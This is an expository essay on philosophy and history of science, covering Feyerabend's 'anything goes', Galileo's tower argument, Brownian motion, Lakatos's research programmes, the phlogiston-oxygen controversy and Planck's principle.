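Feyerabend's best-known slogan is "anything goes". Many readers took it as advice to do whatever they liked. In a preface he wrote in 1987, Feyerabend denied that he held it as a principle and called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". If someone insists on a rule that fits every successful episode in science, Feyerabend answers that only "anything goes" will fit them all, because it forbids nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the slogan as universal but completely empty.

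Philosophers still disagree about how much Feyerabend meant to give up. John Preston thinks the slogan shows that he had stopped giving advice about method. Jamie Shaw argued in 2017 that it has a positive side, because it extends Feyerabend's earlier advice to invent many theories and keep developing them when they run into trouble. Feyerabend's letters, which Matteo Collodel and Eric Oberheim published in two volumes in 2020 and 2024, help explain how he reached the slogan. In 1962 he had argued that Popper's method of falsification works only for commensurable theories. In December 1967 he wrote to Lakatos and Watkins that he was leaving Popper's school, and he extended the point from falsification to every rule of method, saying that each works in some circumstances and fails in others.

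On this reading, Feyerabend did not oppose rules as such. A rule with exceptions may still be the best advice for someone who cannot tell whether their case is one of them. For example, a sailor should normally trust his compass even though it is inaccurate near a large mass of iron.

Feyerabend also drew political conclusions. He wanted governments to separate science from the state, as they had separated church from state, and schools to teach science as one view among many. His argument against fixed rules does not support these conclusions by itself. Astronomers may have no universal method and still predict eclipses better than astrologers predict careers. Feyerabend replied that rival traditions had never had a fair chance to show what they could do. That is a reason to test them, even though it does not show that they would succeed.

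### The stone and the tower

The longest example in *Against Method* is Galileo's defence of the moving earth. One of the best arguments against Copernicus concerned a stone dropped from a tower:

1. The stone falls straight down and lands at the foot of the tower.
2. If the earth turned, it would carry the tower east while the stone was falling.
3. A stone that has left the hand does not share the tower's motion.
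4. So if the earth turned, the stone would land well to the west of the tower.
5. It does not, so the earth does not turn.

At the latitude of Pisa, the ground moves east at about 335 metres a second, and a stone takes about 3.2 seconds to fall 50 metres. If the third premise were true, the stone should land more than a kilometre from the tower. Other everyday facts also seemed to show that the Earth stands still. Experimental History's *The Anarchist and the Hockey Stick* gives the example of earthquakes, when the ground does move and buildings fall down.

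The third premise usually went unstated. Feyerabend called such an assumption a natural interpretation, an idea so closely attached to an observation that people do not notice they have added it. Anyone watching the stone sees it stay close to the wall of the tower. People described this as falling straight down, and assumed that a stone that appears to fall straight down really does.

In his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Galileo replaced this assumption with two others, that people notice only the motion they do not share and that a dropped stone keeps the sideways motion it had in the hand. The stone and the tower then both travel a kilometre east during the fall, and the stone lands at the foot. One character imagines an artist who draws throughout a voyage from Venice to the coast of Syria. The tip of the pen traces a line across the Mediterranean, with tiny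 wiggles, but the paper shows only the wiggles because it has made the same voyage.

Feyerabend thought Galileo first accepted that the earth moves and then looked for assumptions about motion that would make this consistent with what people see. Galileo had no developed physics to support those assumptions, and in his youth he had believed that the motion a thrower gives to a stone fades away. Yet the *Dialogue* presents the new view of motion as something readers already know and only need to remember. Feyerabend argued that they knew it only for ships and carriages. Galileo extended it to everything and hid the size of that step with what Feyerabend called propaganda.

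Other philosophers think Galileo had better reasons than this. Maurice Finocchiaro, who has written several books on Galileo's reasoning, stresses Galileo's charge that the tower argument is circular. We see the stone fall along the tower. To know that its path is also straight in space, we must first know that the tower is standing still, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Galileo could make this point without any new physics.

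A follower of Aristotle can remove the circularity by claiming only that the stone lands at the foot of the tower. Both sides accept that, but it counts against a moving earth only when combined with the third premise, which people can test on a ship. Suppose a stone takes two seconds to fall from the mast of a ship moving at five metres a second. If the stone loses the ship's motion when it leaves the hand, it should land ten metres behind the mast. Simplicio, the Aristotelian in the *Dialogue*, believes this happens. Galileo's spokesman says that the stone lands at the foot of the mast, and that he is sure of it without having tried. Gassendi tried it on a galley at Marseille in 1640, and the stone landed at the foot of the mast.

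Feyerabend was right that in 1632 Galileo was more confident than his evidence allowed. But Galileo could answer the tower argument without proving his own account of motion. He needed only good reasons to doubt the third premise, and everyday experience on ships gave him some. He broke the rule that scientists should drop a theory as soon as a fact seems to contradict it, but not the more careful rule that they may question an auxiliary assumption if they can then test it.

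Much later, dropped stones became evidence that the earth turns. The top of a shaft is farther from the earth's axis than the bottom and moves east slightly faster, so a falling object should land a little to the east. In 1831 the German physicist Ferdinand Reich dropped balls down a mine shaft 158 metres deep. On average they landed about 28 millimetres to the east, close to the predicted 27.5. On the old assumption about motion, they should have landed about 1.7 kilometres to the west if the earth was turning.

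### Why Feyerabend wanted more theories

In the tower example, a scientist protects a new theory from the facts. Feyerabend also thought that new theories could help scientists find facts that count against old theories.

Feyerabend first stated the opposing view as fairly as he could. It holds that scientists should change a theory only when facts force them to, so they should spend their time collecting facts. On this view, inventing a second theory that fits the same facts uses up time and people, and adopting it would mean rewriting textbooks for no gain. Feyerabend replied that this is sound advice only if scientists can find the facts that would refute a theory without considering any alternative to it. He called this assumption the autonomy principle and thought Brownian motion was a counterexample.

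In 1827 the Scottish botanist Robert Brown saw through a microscope that tiny particles from pollen grains never stop jiggling in water. Classical thermodynamics treats heat without reference to molecules, and its second law implies that nothing can keep drawing work from the heat of surroundings at a single temperature. A Brownian particle seems to do this, because friction with the water should stop it within a tiny fraction of a second, and only the heat of the water could be supplying the energy that must keep it moving.

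According to Feyerabend, nobody could have shown this by direct measurement. An experimenter would have had to follow the particle's exact path, work out the energy it used in overcoming friction, and check that the water lost the same amount of heat. At room temperature, the particle's average kinetic energy is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Taking that much heat from a cube of water a thousandth of a millimetre wide would cool it by little more than a billionth of a degree. Feyerabend guessed that without the kinetic theory of heat, physicists would have treated Brownian motion as a curiosity.

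Even with the kinetic theory, physicists at first measured the wrong thing, the speed of the Brownian particles. In 1900 the Austrian physicist Felix Exner reported that the particles moved far more slowly than the theory required, which suggested that molecules were not responsible for the motion. Einstein explained the discrepancy. A particle changes direction so often that an observer who notes its position every second misses nearly all of its path, so the speed he calculates depends on how often he looks.

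In 1905 Einstein used the kinetic theory to predict how far a particle gets instead of how fast it goes. If x is its displacement along one direction after time t, the average of x² is

RTt / (3πηaN),

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid, a the radius of the particle and N the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity of a substance. The typical displacement grows with the square root of time, so a particle takes four times as long to get twice as far. Einstein calculated that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide should move about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in one second and 6 in a minute. An observer who looks every second therefore calculates a speed about eight times as high as one who looks every minute.

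Einstein later recalled that he had been looking for evidence of atoms and did not know that observers had been describing Brownian motion for decades. The French physicist Jean Perrin tested Einstein's prediction from 1908 by recording the positions of particles of known size at regular intervals. He used the formula to calculate Avogadro's number and compared the result with values from quite different phenomena, such as the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The values all fell between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, a chapter of the American philosopher Deborah Mayo's 1996 book on experiment, quotes Perrin's hope of finding a basis "from which to attack or defend the Kinetic Theory". Perrin also checked separately, without assuming that molecules exist, that the displacements were as irregular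 as the formula assumes.

### A test without a neutral language

Feyerabend considered classical thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of heat incommensurable, so on his view no prediction of one could contradict a prediction of the other. Yet he called Perrin's work a crucial experiment. He thought it favoured the kinetic theory because that theory had predicted something new and exact, about which classical thermodynamics made no prediction. Accepting the kinetic theory then means accepting that heat is molecular motion and that the second law has exceptions, so the older account of heat must be rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Feyerabend took the example from the physicist David Bohm, who pointed out that the kinetic theory had once lacked new evidence, just as his own unorthodox version of quantum theory did.

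This shows how scientists can compare two theories without a language that is neutral about everything, but not that they can do without neutral descriptions altogether. Perrin's results were distances in thousandths of a millimetre and times in seconds, and a physicist who did not believe in molecules could check them. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had long argued that science could do without atoms, could read the measurements before he accepted the theory. He had changed his mind by 1909, and gave the agreement between Brownian motion and the kinetic theory as one of his reasons.

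Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, denied that the history supports Feyerabend. He argued that physicists did not need a rival theory, and did not think they needed one, to describe Brownian motion in a way that directly refutes thermodynamics. Their difficulty was showing that their descriptions were correct. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had said in a 1904 lecture, a year before Einstein's paper, that Brownian motion turns heat back into movement, contrary to the accepted law. Laymon allowed that a successful rival gives scientists more reason to trust a description that refutes the old theory.

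Couvalis (1988) defended Feyerabend in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*. He argued that nobody had refuted the second law of thermodynamics before physicists confirmed the predictions of the kinetic theory, and that nobody could have refuted it without confirming remarkable predictions of some rival theory.

Poincaré's lecture shows that physicists could suspect a conflict before they had Einstein's formula. But Poincaré already knew the kinetic theory and mentioned it in the same passage, so the lecture does not show that they could have suspected the conflict without that theory. We have no way to test whether they could have. The safest conclusion is that the rival theory let physicists measure a conflict they had only suspected, which is enough to make rival theories worth having.

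The example also bears on Kuhn's claim, in defence of normal science, that scientists who work within one paradigm will discover its faults by themselves. Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, use Einstein's predictions to defend Feyerabend's pluralism against this claim. Brownian motion had been known for almost eighty years, and work within classical thermodynamics had not turned it into a crisis. Feyerabend had attacked Kuhn on this point as early as 1961, in a letter calling a draft of Kuhn's book "ideology covered up as history".

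The success of one rival theory does not justify pursuing an unlimited number of them. By 1905 physicists had been developing the kinetic theory for half a century, and it already explained much about gases. In his chapter on Brownian motion, Feyerabend recommended only alternatives that fit the known facts. Two chapters later he dropped even that condition, because he thought no interesting theory fits all the known facts. This leaves scientists with no advice about which of the theories that conflict with known facts are worth pursuing.

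### Lakatos's research programmes

In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 volume, Lakatos argued that scientists should judge a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme, rather than a single theory at a single moment. The theories in a programme share a hard core of assumptions that scientists agree not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. When a prediction fails, scientists instead change the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core.

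A programme is progressive if its changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of these predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if scientists only adjust it afterwards to fit facts that others have found. Lakatos thought that scientists have good reason to prefer a progressive programme to a degenerating rival.

Followers of Newton made the same change to the protective belt twice, with different results. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained the irregular motion of Uranus by assuming that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. By Lakatos's standard, the first change was a success and the second a failure, although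 nobody could have told from their logic in advance which would succeed.

The standard needs a definition of a new fact. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915, so it was not new in the ordinary sense. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos's, proposed in 1973 that a fact is new for a theory if scientists did not use it to construct the theory. Einstein had not adjusted any constant to get the 43 arcseconds, so on this definition they count in favour of his theory. But applying the definition requires knowing how the inventor of a theory arrived at it, and the records may not show this.

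Lakatos did not want to reject young research programmes too early, and he accepted that old ones can recover. In 1815, for example, the English doctor William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so their weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists found that chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5 times hydrogen's. A century later, scientists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one. Anyone who had abandoned Prout's idea because of chlorine would have missed what was right in it.

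### How long to wait

Feyerabend argued that if a degenerating programme may recover after a century, Lakatos's standard never requires a scientist to leave it. It could do so only with a time limit, and any limit would be arbitrary, since a scientist who may wait ten years can ask why he should not wait eleven. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos had described anarchism in disguise, and dedicated *Against Method* to him as a "fellow-anarchist".

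Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to judge the record of a research programme, not telling scientists which one to pursue. A scientist may stay with a degenerating programme if he admits that its record is poor and that he is taking a risk. Lakatos added that journals may refuse to publish its papers and foundations may refuse to fund it. This gives the standard some practical effect, but it also raises Feyerabend's question again. If a scientist may reasonably stay with the programme, it is not obvious why a foundation may reasonably cut off the money he needs to revive it.

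Alan Musgrave, who edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, suggested in 1976 that the advice should be for the community and not for individuals. A community can put most of its effort into progressive programmes and leave a little for the others, without telling any particular scientist where to work. This answers the demand for a time limit, because funders can reduce support gradually as a programme keeps failing to predict anything. They still have to decide how quickly to do so, and Lakatos gave no formula for this.

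Feyerabend also questioned where the standard got its authority. Lakatos defended it by showing that it agreed with leading scientists' judgements of particular achievements. Feyerabend objected that leading scientists often disagree, that some of them judge theories they know little about, and that Lakatos had never shown their standards to be better than anyone else's. A follower of Lakatos can defend the standard without appealing to leading scientists, because a programme that is adjusted only after the results are known can be made to fit almost any result, so its fit is weak evidence. Le Verrier named a place in the sky before anyone had looked there, and even an astronomer who rejected Newton's theory could have checked his prediction with a telescope.

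## Phlogiston and oxygen as a test case

Kuhn thought that the chemistries of phlogiston and oxygen were incommensurable. In the 1770s and 1780s, Joseph Priestley in England defended phlogiston against Antoine Lavoisier in France. Both were leading chemists, and they did many of the same experiments but explained them in opposite ways. They published enough detail for us to compare what they observed, what they meant by their words and what they expected of a good theory.

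### Burning and weight

Early in the eighteenth century, the German chemist Georg Stahl used the name "phlogiston" for a substance he thought all combustible things contain and give off when they burn. On his theory, a metal heated in air gives off phlogiston and turns into a powder called a calx. As Allchin explains in *Phlogiston After Oxygen*, chemists could get the metal back by heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston. Priestley thought that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold.

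Lavoisier came to think that a burning body takes something from the air, which he named oxygen. On his theory, a calx is a metal combined with oxygen, and charcoal restores the metal by taking the oxygen away. The two theories therefore disagree about which substance is the compound:

Stahl: metal = calx + phlogiston.

Lavoisier: calx = metal + oxygen.

Weighing seems to settle the dispute between the two theories. In 1772 the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general get heavier when they turn into calxes. Chemists had not always been sure of this because the powerful lenses they used for heating could vaporise some of the calx, as the science writer Philip Ball points out. In 1774 Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed glass vessel and found that the vessel's weight did not change. When he opened it, air rushed in, and this air weighed about as much as the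 tin had gained.

Phlogistonists accepted that metals gain weight when they turn to calx. A few of them suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, but most said that a metal gives off phlogiston and also takes in something heavier. For example, 100 grams of tin make about 127 grams of calx. Because a balance measures only the net change, Lavoisier could say that the tin had gained 27 grams of oxygen, and a phlogistonist could say that it had lost 1 gram of phlogiston and gained 28 grams of something else.

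Lavoisier asked why anyone should assume a loss of phlogiston when the gain of oxygen alone explained the weights. Phlogistonists could answer that phlogiston also explained the heat and flame. To explain these, Lavoisier needed an unobservable substance of his own, caloric, which he thought oxygen gas releases when it combines. Both sides came to think that weights matter. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015) cites the historian Frederic Holmes, who found that by the mid-1770s Priestley agreed that chemists should determine what a substance contains by weighing. But Priestley had little practice at this and never got stable measurements.

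### The gas from mercury calx

In August 1774 Priestley used a lens to heat the red calx of mercury and collected the gas that came off. He tested the quality of airs by mixing them with nitric oxide and measuring how much the mixture shrank. On this test, the new gas was four or five times as good as ordinary air. Priestley thought that the calx had taken phlogiston out of the air, leaving air that could absorb more phlogiston than usual and so keep a candle burning longer. He called the gas "dephlogisticated air". (The Swedish pharmacist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had made the same gas by 1772 but did not publish his results until 1777.)

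Lavoisier repeated Priestley's experiment and later ran the reaction in both directions. He heated mercury for twelve days in about 50 cubic inches of air. The air lost 7 or 8 cubic inches, and 45 grains of red calx formed. When he heated the calx more strongly, he got back 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of Priestley's gas. He mixed the gas with the air left over from the first stage and got something very like ordinary air. Lavoisier concluded that the mercury had removed one part of the air and then given it back. A follower of Priestley could reply that mixing air with too much phlogiston and air with too little should also give ordinary air.

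Kuhn claimed that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Priestley had seen dephlogisticated air. But both men saw a red powder turn into liquid mercury and a candle burn brightly in the gas, and each could follow the other's instructions. Even if their training changed how these things looked to them, they still agreed on these observations.

Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about one result. Priestley said that a careful chemist who turned a calx back into metal would always find some fixed air, now called carbon dioxide. Lavoisier said that any fixed air came from dirty equipment or impure materials. Kusch treats this as an example of what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenters' regress. Each side judges whether an experiment was competent by whether it gave the right result, but they disagree about what the right result is. This is a serious obstacle to neutral evidence, but the two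 men could see the same things. Both knew how to recognise fixed air, which turns limewater cloudy. They disagreed about where it came from, which chemists could investigate with purer materials.

### The making and splitting of water

In 1783 Priestley seemed to have isolated phlogiston. He heated lead calx in "inflammable air", the gas now called hydrogen, which he then thought was pure phlogiston. The calx turned into shiny lead and the gas disappeared, as he had predicted. Lavoisier had no explanation for this.

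Lavoisier found an explanation for Priestley's result in the work of the English chemist Henry Cavendish, who in 1781 had exploded a mixture of inflammable air and dephlogisticated air and got water. Lavoisier inferred that water is a compound of the two gases. Priestley's lead calx must therefore have contained oxygen, which combined with the inflammable air to make water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he would not have noticed the small amount it produced. When he repeated it over mercury, he found the water.

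Cavendish explained the water differently. He thought that both gases already contained it, and that inflammable air had too much phlogiston and dephlogisticated air too little. Priestley adopted this view in 1784. Cavendish and Lavoisier could now explain the same three results:

| Experiment | Result | Cavendish's explanation | Lavoisier's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explode the two gases together | Water | Phlogiston passes from one gas to the other and leaves water | The gases combine to form water |
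| Heat lead calx in inflammable air | Lead and water | The calx takes phlogiston from the gas and leaves water | The gas takes oxygen from the calx |
| Pass steam over red-hot iron | Iron calx and inflammable air | The iron gives phlogiston to some of the water and absorbs the rest | The iron takes oxygen from the water |

In 1784 Cavendish wrote that adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water, so it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which of the two explanations was right. This is underdetermination, since both sides accepted the results and understood each other's explanations.

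Lavoisier tried to decide the matter by weighing. In 1785, in front of an audience, he passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings. He found that the weight the barrel gained plus the weight of the inflammable air equalled the weight of the water used up. He announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The modern figures are about 0.888 and 0.112, so six of his eight decimal places were meaningless. The phlogistonists were right to doubt his precision, but they had less reason to doubt that the weights had to balance at all.

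In 1976 the philosopher Alan Musgrave used Lakatos's standard to argue that the phlogiston programme degenerated after 1783, while Lavoisier's kept making successful new predictions. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang replies in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that Lavoisier had not predicted that hydrogen and oxygen would form water either. Lavoisier had expected them to form an acid, and repeatedly tried to make one between 1777 and 1782. Chang adds that Cavendish could deduce the result with hot iron just as easily as Lavoisier could.

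Chang is right about who predicted what. But anyone could collect and weigh Lavoisier's hydrogen and oxygen, whereas nobody had shown that either gas contained water before the two combined. And once Cavendish and Priestley stopped identifying inflammable air with phlogiston, they no longer had an isolated sample of it. The French chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet, who changed sides in 1785, explained in a letter that he had defended phlogiston for as long as Lavoisier could not say where inflammable air came from.

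### Kirwan changes his mind and Priestley does not

In his 1787 *Essay on Phlogiston*, the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan still held that inflammable air is phlogiston and that it combines with dephlogisticated air to form water at high temperatures and fixed air at low ones. Within a year Marie-Anne Lavoisier had translated the book into French, and her husband and his colleagues had published it with replies to each chapter.

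Kusch reports that Kirwan conceded in 1791 mainly because he knew of "no clear and decisive experiment" in which phlogiston and dephlogisticated air formed fixed air. Lavoisier had relied on this objection, which came from Cavendish, another believer in phlogiston. Chemists with three different theories therefore agreed on what evidence Kirwan needed and that he did not have it. However, the objection refuted only Kirwan's version of the phlogiston theory, and Chang points out that Cavendish's version did not have this problem.

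According to Kusch, Priestley accepted the oxygen theory of acids from 1788 and the oxidation of metals from 1796, but he believed in phlogiston until he died in 1804. One of his late objections was a good one. He heated thoroughly dried iron calx with charcoal and got an inflammable gas. If the gas was hydrogen, Lavoisier's followers could not explain where it came from, since no water was present. In 1801 the English chemist William Cruickshank showed that it was what we now call carbon monoxide, which contains only carbon and oxygen, but Priestley was still not convinced.

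Kuhn thought Priestley was unreasonable to resist for as long as he did, but that no historian could find a point at which his resistance became illogical. The history of the inflammable gas supports both parts of this judgement. Before 1801, Priestley had an anomaly that his opponents could not explain. Afterwards, he could still defend phlogiston without contradicting himself, but he had lost one of his best reasons for doing so.

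### Why metals resemble one another

When chemists gave up phlogiston, they also lost an explanation of why metals resemble one another, a standard example of Kuhn loss. Metals are shiny and can be hammered into shape, while their calxes are mostly dull and crumbly. Phlogistonists held that all metals contain phlogiston, which gives them their metallic properties. Lavoisier classified the metals as separate elements and had no explanation for the resemblance.

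Physicists now explain the shine of metals by electrons that move freely through them. Some admirers of phlogiston see this as a partial vindication, because metals do share something that they lose when they become calxes. But phlogistonists thought that charcoal was also full of phlogiston, and charcoal is black and brittle. They had raised a real question, but they could not explain why phlogiston would make metals shiny and malleable but not charcoal.

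How much the loss matters depends on what one wants from chemistry. Chemists called phlogiston a principle, meaning an ingredient that gives other substances its own characteristic properties. Someone who wanted chemistry to explain properties therefore had more reason to keep it than someone who mainly wanted to know what substances are made of, and in what proportions. Chang thinks that chemists had been moving towards the study of composition for decades before Lavoisier, and that this trend explains why phlogiston never came back. Kusch objects that Lavoisier did a great deal to create the trend. Lavoisier himself kept some principles, since he thought that oxygen makes things acidic and caloric makes them fluid.

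### What "dephlogisticated air" referred to

If there is no phlogiston, no gas is air with the phlogiston removed, so "dephlogisticated air" seems to refer to nothing. But Priestley breathed the gas and reported that his chest felt light for some time afterwards, and it would be odd to say that his report was about nothing.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that what Priestley referred to by "dephlogisticated air" depended on the occasion. Sometimes Priestley meant the gas he had made and breathed, and then he referred to oxygen. At other times he meant air without the substance that burning bodies give off, and then he referred to nothing. Kitcher called the full range of ways speakers fix a term's reference its reference potential. On his view, Priestley's and Lavoisier's terms had different reference potentials, so neither man could simply swap his word for the other's.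 Kitcher still held that many of Priestley's sentences were true statements about oxygen.

Critics object that there is no principled way to sort the occasions. Suppose Priestley says that dephlogisticated air keeps a mouse alive longer because it has room for more phlogiston. He is both describing the gas in his jar and relying on his theory, and he does not distinguish the two. Kuhn raised a different problem in his 1982 paper *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*. If a translator writes "oxygen" in some of Priestley's sentences and leaves gaps in others, a modern reader cannot see why Priestley thought the sentences belonged together. Kuhn concluded that the reader has to learn the old vocabulary.

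Kuhn's objection is a good one if the goal is to understand Priestley's theory, but a chemist can test the theory with less understanding. In practice, chemists could use "dephlogisticated air" interchangeably with other names for the gas, such as "vital air", even though "dephlogisticated" on its own had no equivalent in Lavoisier's chemistry. Kirwan and Lavoisier could therefore agree on which gas an experiment required.

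*Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* adds the complication that rival chemical theories may need incompatible theories of reference to make sense of them. Bishop and Stich, in *The Flight to Reference*, doubt that philosophers should rely on reference here. They say philosophers often propose a theory of reference, use it to show that some term refers, and then draw a conclusion about truth or about what exists, but that the last step always needs a defence, which nobody gives. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, thinks that some phlogiston terms do refer, but that the theory's real success was to describe part of the causal structure of the world correctly. For example, burning and rusting are the same kind of process, and charcoal reverses it in calxes, whether or not "phlogiston" refers to anything.

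### Whether chemists dropped phlogiston too soon

Chang thinks that the evidence in the 1780s did not clearly favour either theory, and that critics of phlogiston ignore Lavoisier's failures. Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none. He also thought that the heat of a fire comes from caloric released by oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas because one of its solid ingredients supplies the oxygen. Chang also lists more than twenty chemists who rejected Lavoisier's system or accepted only part of it.

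In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang argued that chemists should have kept both the phlogiston and oxygen systems, a position he called pluralism. He thought each system solved the problems its followers cared about most. Lavoisier's followers cared about simplicity and the chemistry of salts, while phlogistonists cared about completeness and the weather. Chang also thought that phlogistonists might have got to electrons and chemical energy sooner if others had let them continue.

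Kusch questions the list. Three of the chemists on it had died by 1786, and another, Berthollet, was one of Lavoisier's closest allies, though he rejected Lavoisier's theory of acids. The historian Carleton Perrin counted 45 French authors who had accepted Lavoisier's central claims by 1789, 24 more who supported them in the 1790s, and 6 who kept resisting. The resisters were only 8 per cent of the total, but this does not show whether the majority had good reasons.

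Kusch's stronger objection is that there was no single phlogiston system to keep. Around 1790 Cavendish thought that calxes contain water, Kirwan thought that they contain fixed air, and the German chemist Friedrich Gren denied that they absorb anything from the air. In reply to the general complaint, Chang rightly says that disagreement among phlogistonists does not make any one of them irrational, but anyone who wants to keep "the phlogiston system" still has to say which theory to keep. Those who linked phlogiston with electricity also disagreed with one another, and the Dutch scientist Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the subject, adopted Lavoisier's theory in 1785.

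Other scholars argue that the evidence justified the change. Blumenthal and Ladyman, in *On Apparently "Crucial" Experiments and Theory Choice in Chemistry*, discuss two experiments that participants on different sides regarded as turning points. They argue that each experiment decided between testable hypotheses and showed that the winner was approximately true by the standards of the debate. Klein (2014) thinks that Lavoisier shared so much with the phlogistonists that his chemistry was not a scientific revolution. If she is right, chemists could change sides without giving up most of what they knew, and the dispute tests incommensurability less severely than Kuhn supposed. Carrier (2002), in *Incommensurability and empirical comparability*, also uses phlogiston to examine how incommensurable theories can still be compared by experiment.

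Kusch instead grants for the sake of argument that the experiments alone did not decide the matter, but says that most chemists still had overwhelmingly good indirect reasons to follow Lavoisier, such as his record of reliable results. In his main example, several German phlogistonists claimed in 1790 and 1791 that fresh mercury calx gives off no oxygen when heated, and that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water. Chemists in Berlin repeated the experiment many times and always got oxygen. The phlogistonists then said that the oxygen came from water left in the calx, and asked for a test with perfectly dry calx. If oxygen still appeared, they could always say that the calx had not been dry enough.

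In 1793 the Berlin chemist Sigismund Hermbstädt ended the deadlock. He used fresh calx, including some that his opponents had sent him, and sent them some of his own to check. More than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students, watched the experiments. Each time, the oxygen weighed as much as the calx had lost. The leading phlogistonists soon accepted his conclusion.

Kusch emphasises how Hermbstädt won people's trust, which mattered because most German chemists did not see the experiments. But they had reason to trust him, because he had let his opponents supply the material and check the results. The excuse about damp calx was also hard to reconcile with the weights. If water had supplied the oxygen, the calx would have had to lose exactly the oxygen's weight by coincidence.

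Shared evidence therefore refuted Kirwan's account of fixed air and the German claim about fresh calx, and it persuaded Priestley to stop identifying phlogiston with inflammable air. It did not refute the idea of a phlogiston that nobody could isolate and that left a substance whenever oxygen entered it, and vice versa. Chemists had to judge whether such a phlogiston still explained enough to be worth keeping, and how long to wait for its defenders to agree on a theory. Berthollet gave it up in 1785 and Kirwan in 1791. Chang may be right that a few chemists should have kept working with phlogiston after that, but by then the rest had good reason not to believe in it.

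## How scientists have changed frameworks, and tests agreed in advance

Richard Kirwan and Joseph Priestley, both born in 1733, defended phlogiston against Lavoisier. Kirwan gave it up in his late fifties, but Priestley never did. Philosophers can cite Kirwan to support the view that evidence changes scientists' minds, or Priestley to question it. To learn which man was more typical, researchers would need to study many scientists, chosen without first looking at what they decided.

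### Checking philosophers against history

In the 1980s Larry Laudan and seven other scholars complained that philosophers had made many factual claims about how science changes but had tested few of them. *Mudança científica*, the Portuguese version of a 1986 paper by Laudan, Donovan and colleagues, lists the empirical claims of Kuhn, Feyerabend, Lakatos and Laudan himself in nontechnical language. The group replaced Kuhn's "paradigms", Lakatos's "research programmes" and Laudan's "research traditions" with "guiding assumptions", so that historians could test the claims without first taking sides among the philosophers.

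Donovan and Laudan (1988), in *Scrutinizing Science*, collected the case studies that followed. Each contributor compared a historical episode with some of the claims on the list. One used Galileo's support for Copernicus to examine what makes guiding assumptions acceptable. Others used Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether and the fate of Descartes's whirlpool theory between 1687 and 1713 to examine how scientists respond when the evidence poses problems for their guiding assumptions.

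James T. Cushing, a physicist and philosopher, liked the idea of testing philosophers' models against history but doubted this method. He compared some of the claims with recent theoretical physics and concluded that such tests may be largely inconclusive. One difficulty is that the claims depend on one another. Kuhn held that scientists tolerate anomalies during normal science but stop tolerating them in a crisis. A historian who tests only the claim "scientists tolerate anomalies" will find cases for and against it, all of which are consistent with Kuhn's account.

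The choice of cases is also a problem. Kuhn mostly wrote about what scientists usually do, and a single episode can't refute a claim of that kind. Testing it requires a fair sample of episodes, but historians tend to study famous ones that ended in success. Carleton Perrin's count of Lavoisier's French supporters and opponents is closer to a fair sample, although it covers only one revolution.

### Planck's remark

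The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins not by convincing its opponents but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Kuhn quoted the remark in 1962, along with Darwin's hope that young naturalists would judge his theory more fairly than experienced ones. Kuhn thought the older scientists' confidence in the old paradigm was the same confidence that makes normal science possible, so he did not consider them unscientific.

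Planck was complaining about an 1890s dispute over heat. He had argued that heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one, unlike a falling weight, can't be completely reversed, and he felt nobody would listen to him against the authority of men like Wilhelm Ostwald. But Ostwald changed his mind about atoms, a closely related question, at about 55, and he lived until 1932.

The remark combines several claims. One is that older scientists accept new theories more slowly than younger ones. A stronger one is that opponents hardly ever change their minds, so a field changes only as its members are replaced. Both claims leave open whether opponents merely keep their own opinions or also prevent others from working on the new theory.

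David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim about age in "Planck's Principle" (1978). They studied 67 British scientists who were already adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. By 1869 about three quarters of them accepted that species evolve, far too many for the stronger claim to be true. Those who accepted evolution had been about 40 on average in 1859, and those who still rejected it about 48. Age made some difference, but it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the theory.

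The result depends on what counts as accepting Darwin's theory. By 1880 nearly all biologists agreed that species evolve, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause, and support for natural selection declined for the rest of the century. Darwin's readers could accept one part of his framework and reject another, which fits Laudan's model of piecemeal change better than the idea of a sudden conversion.

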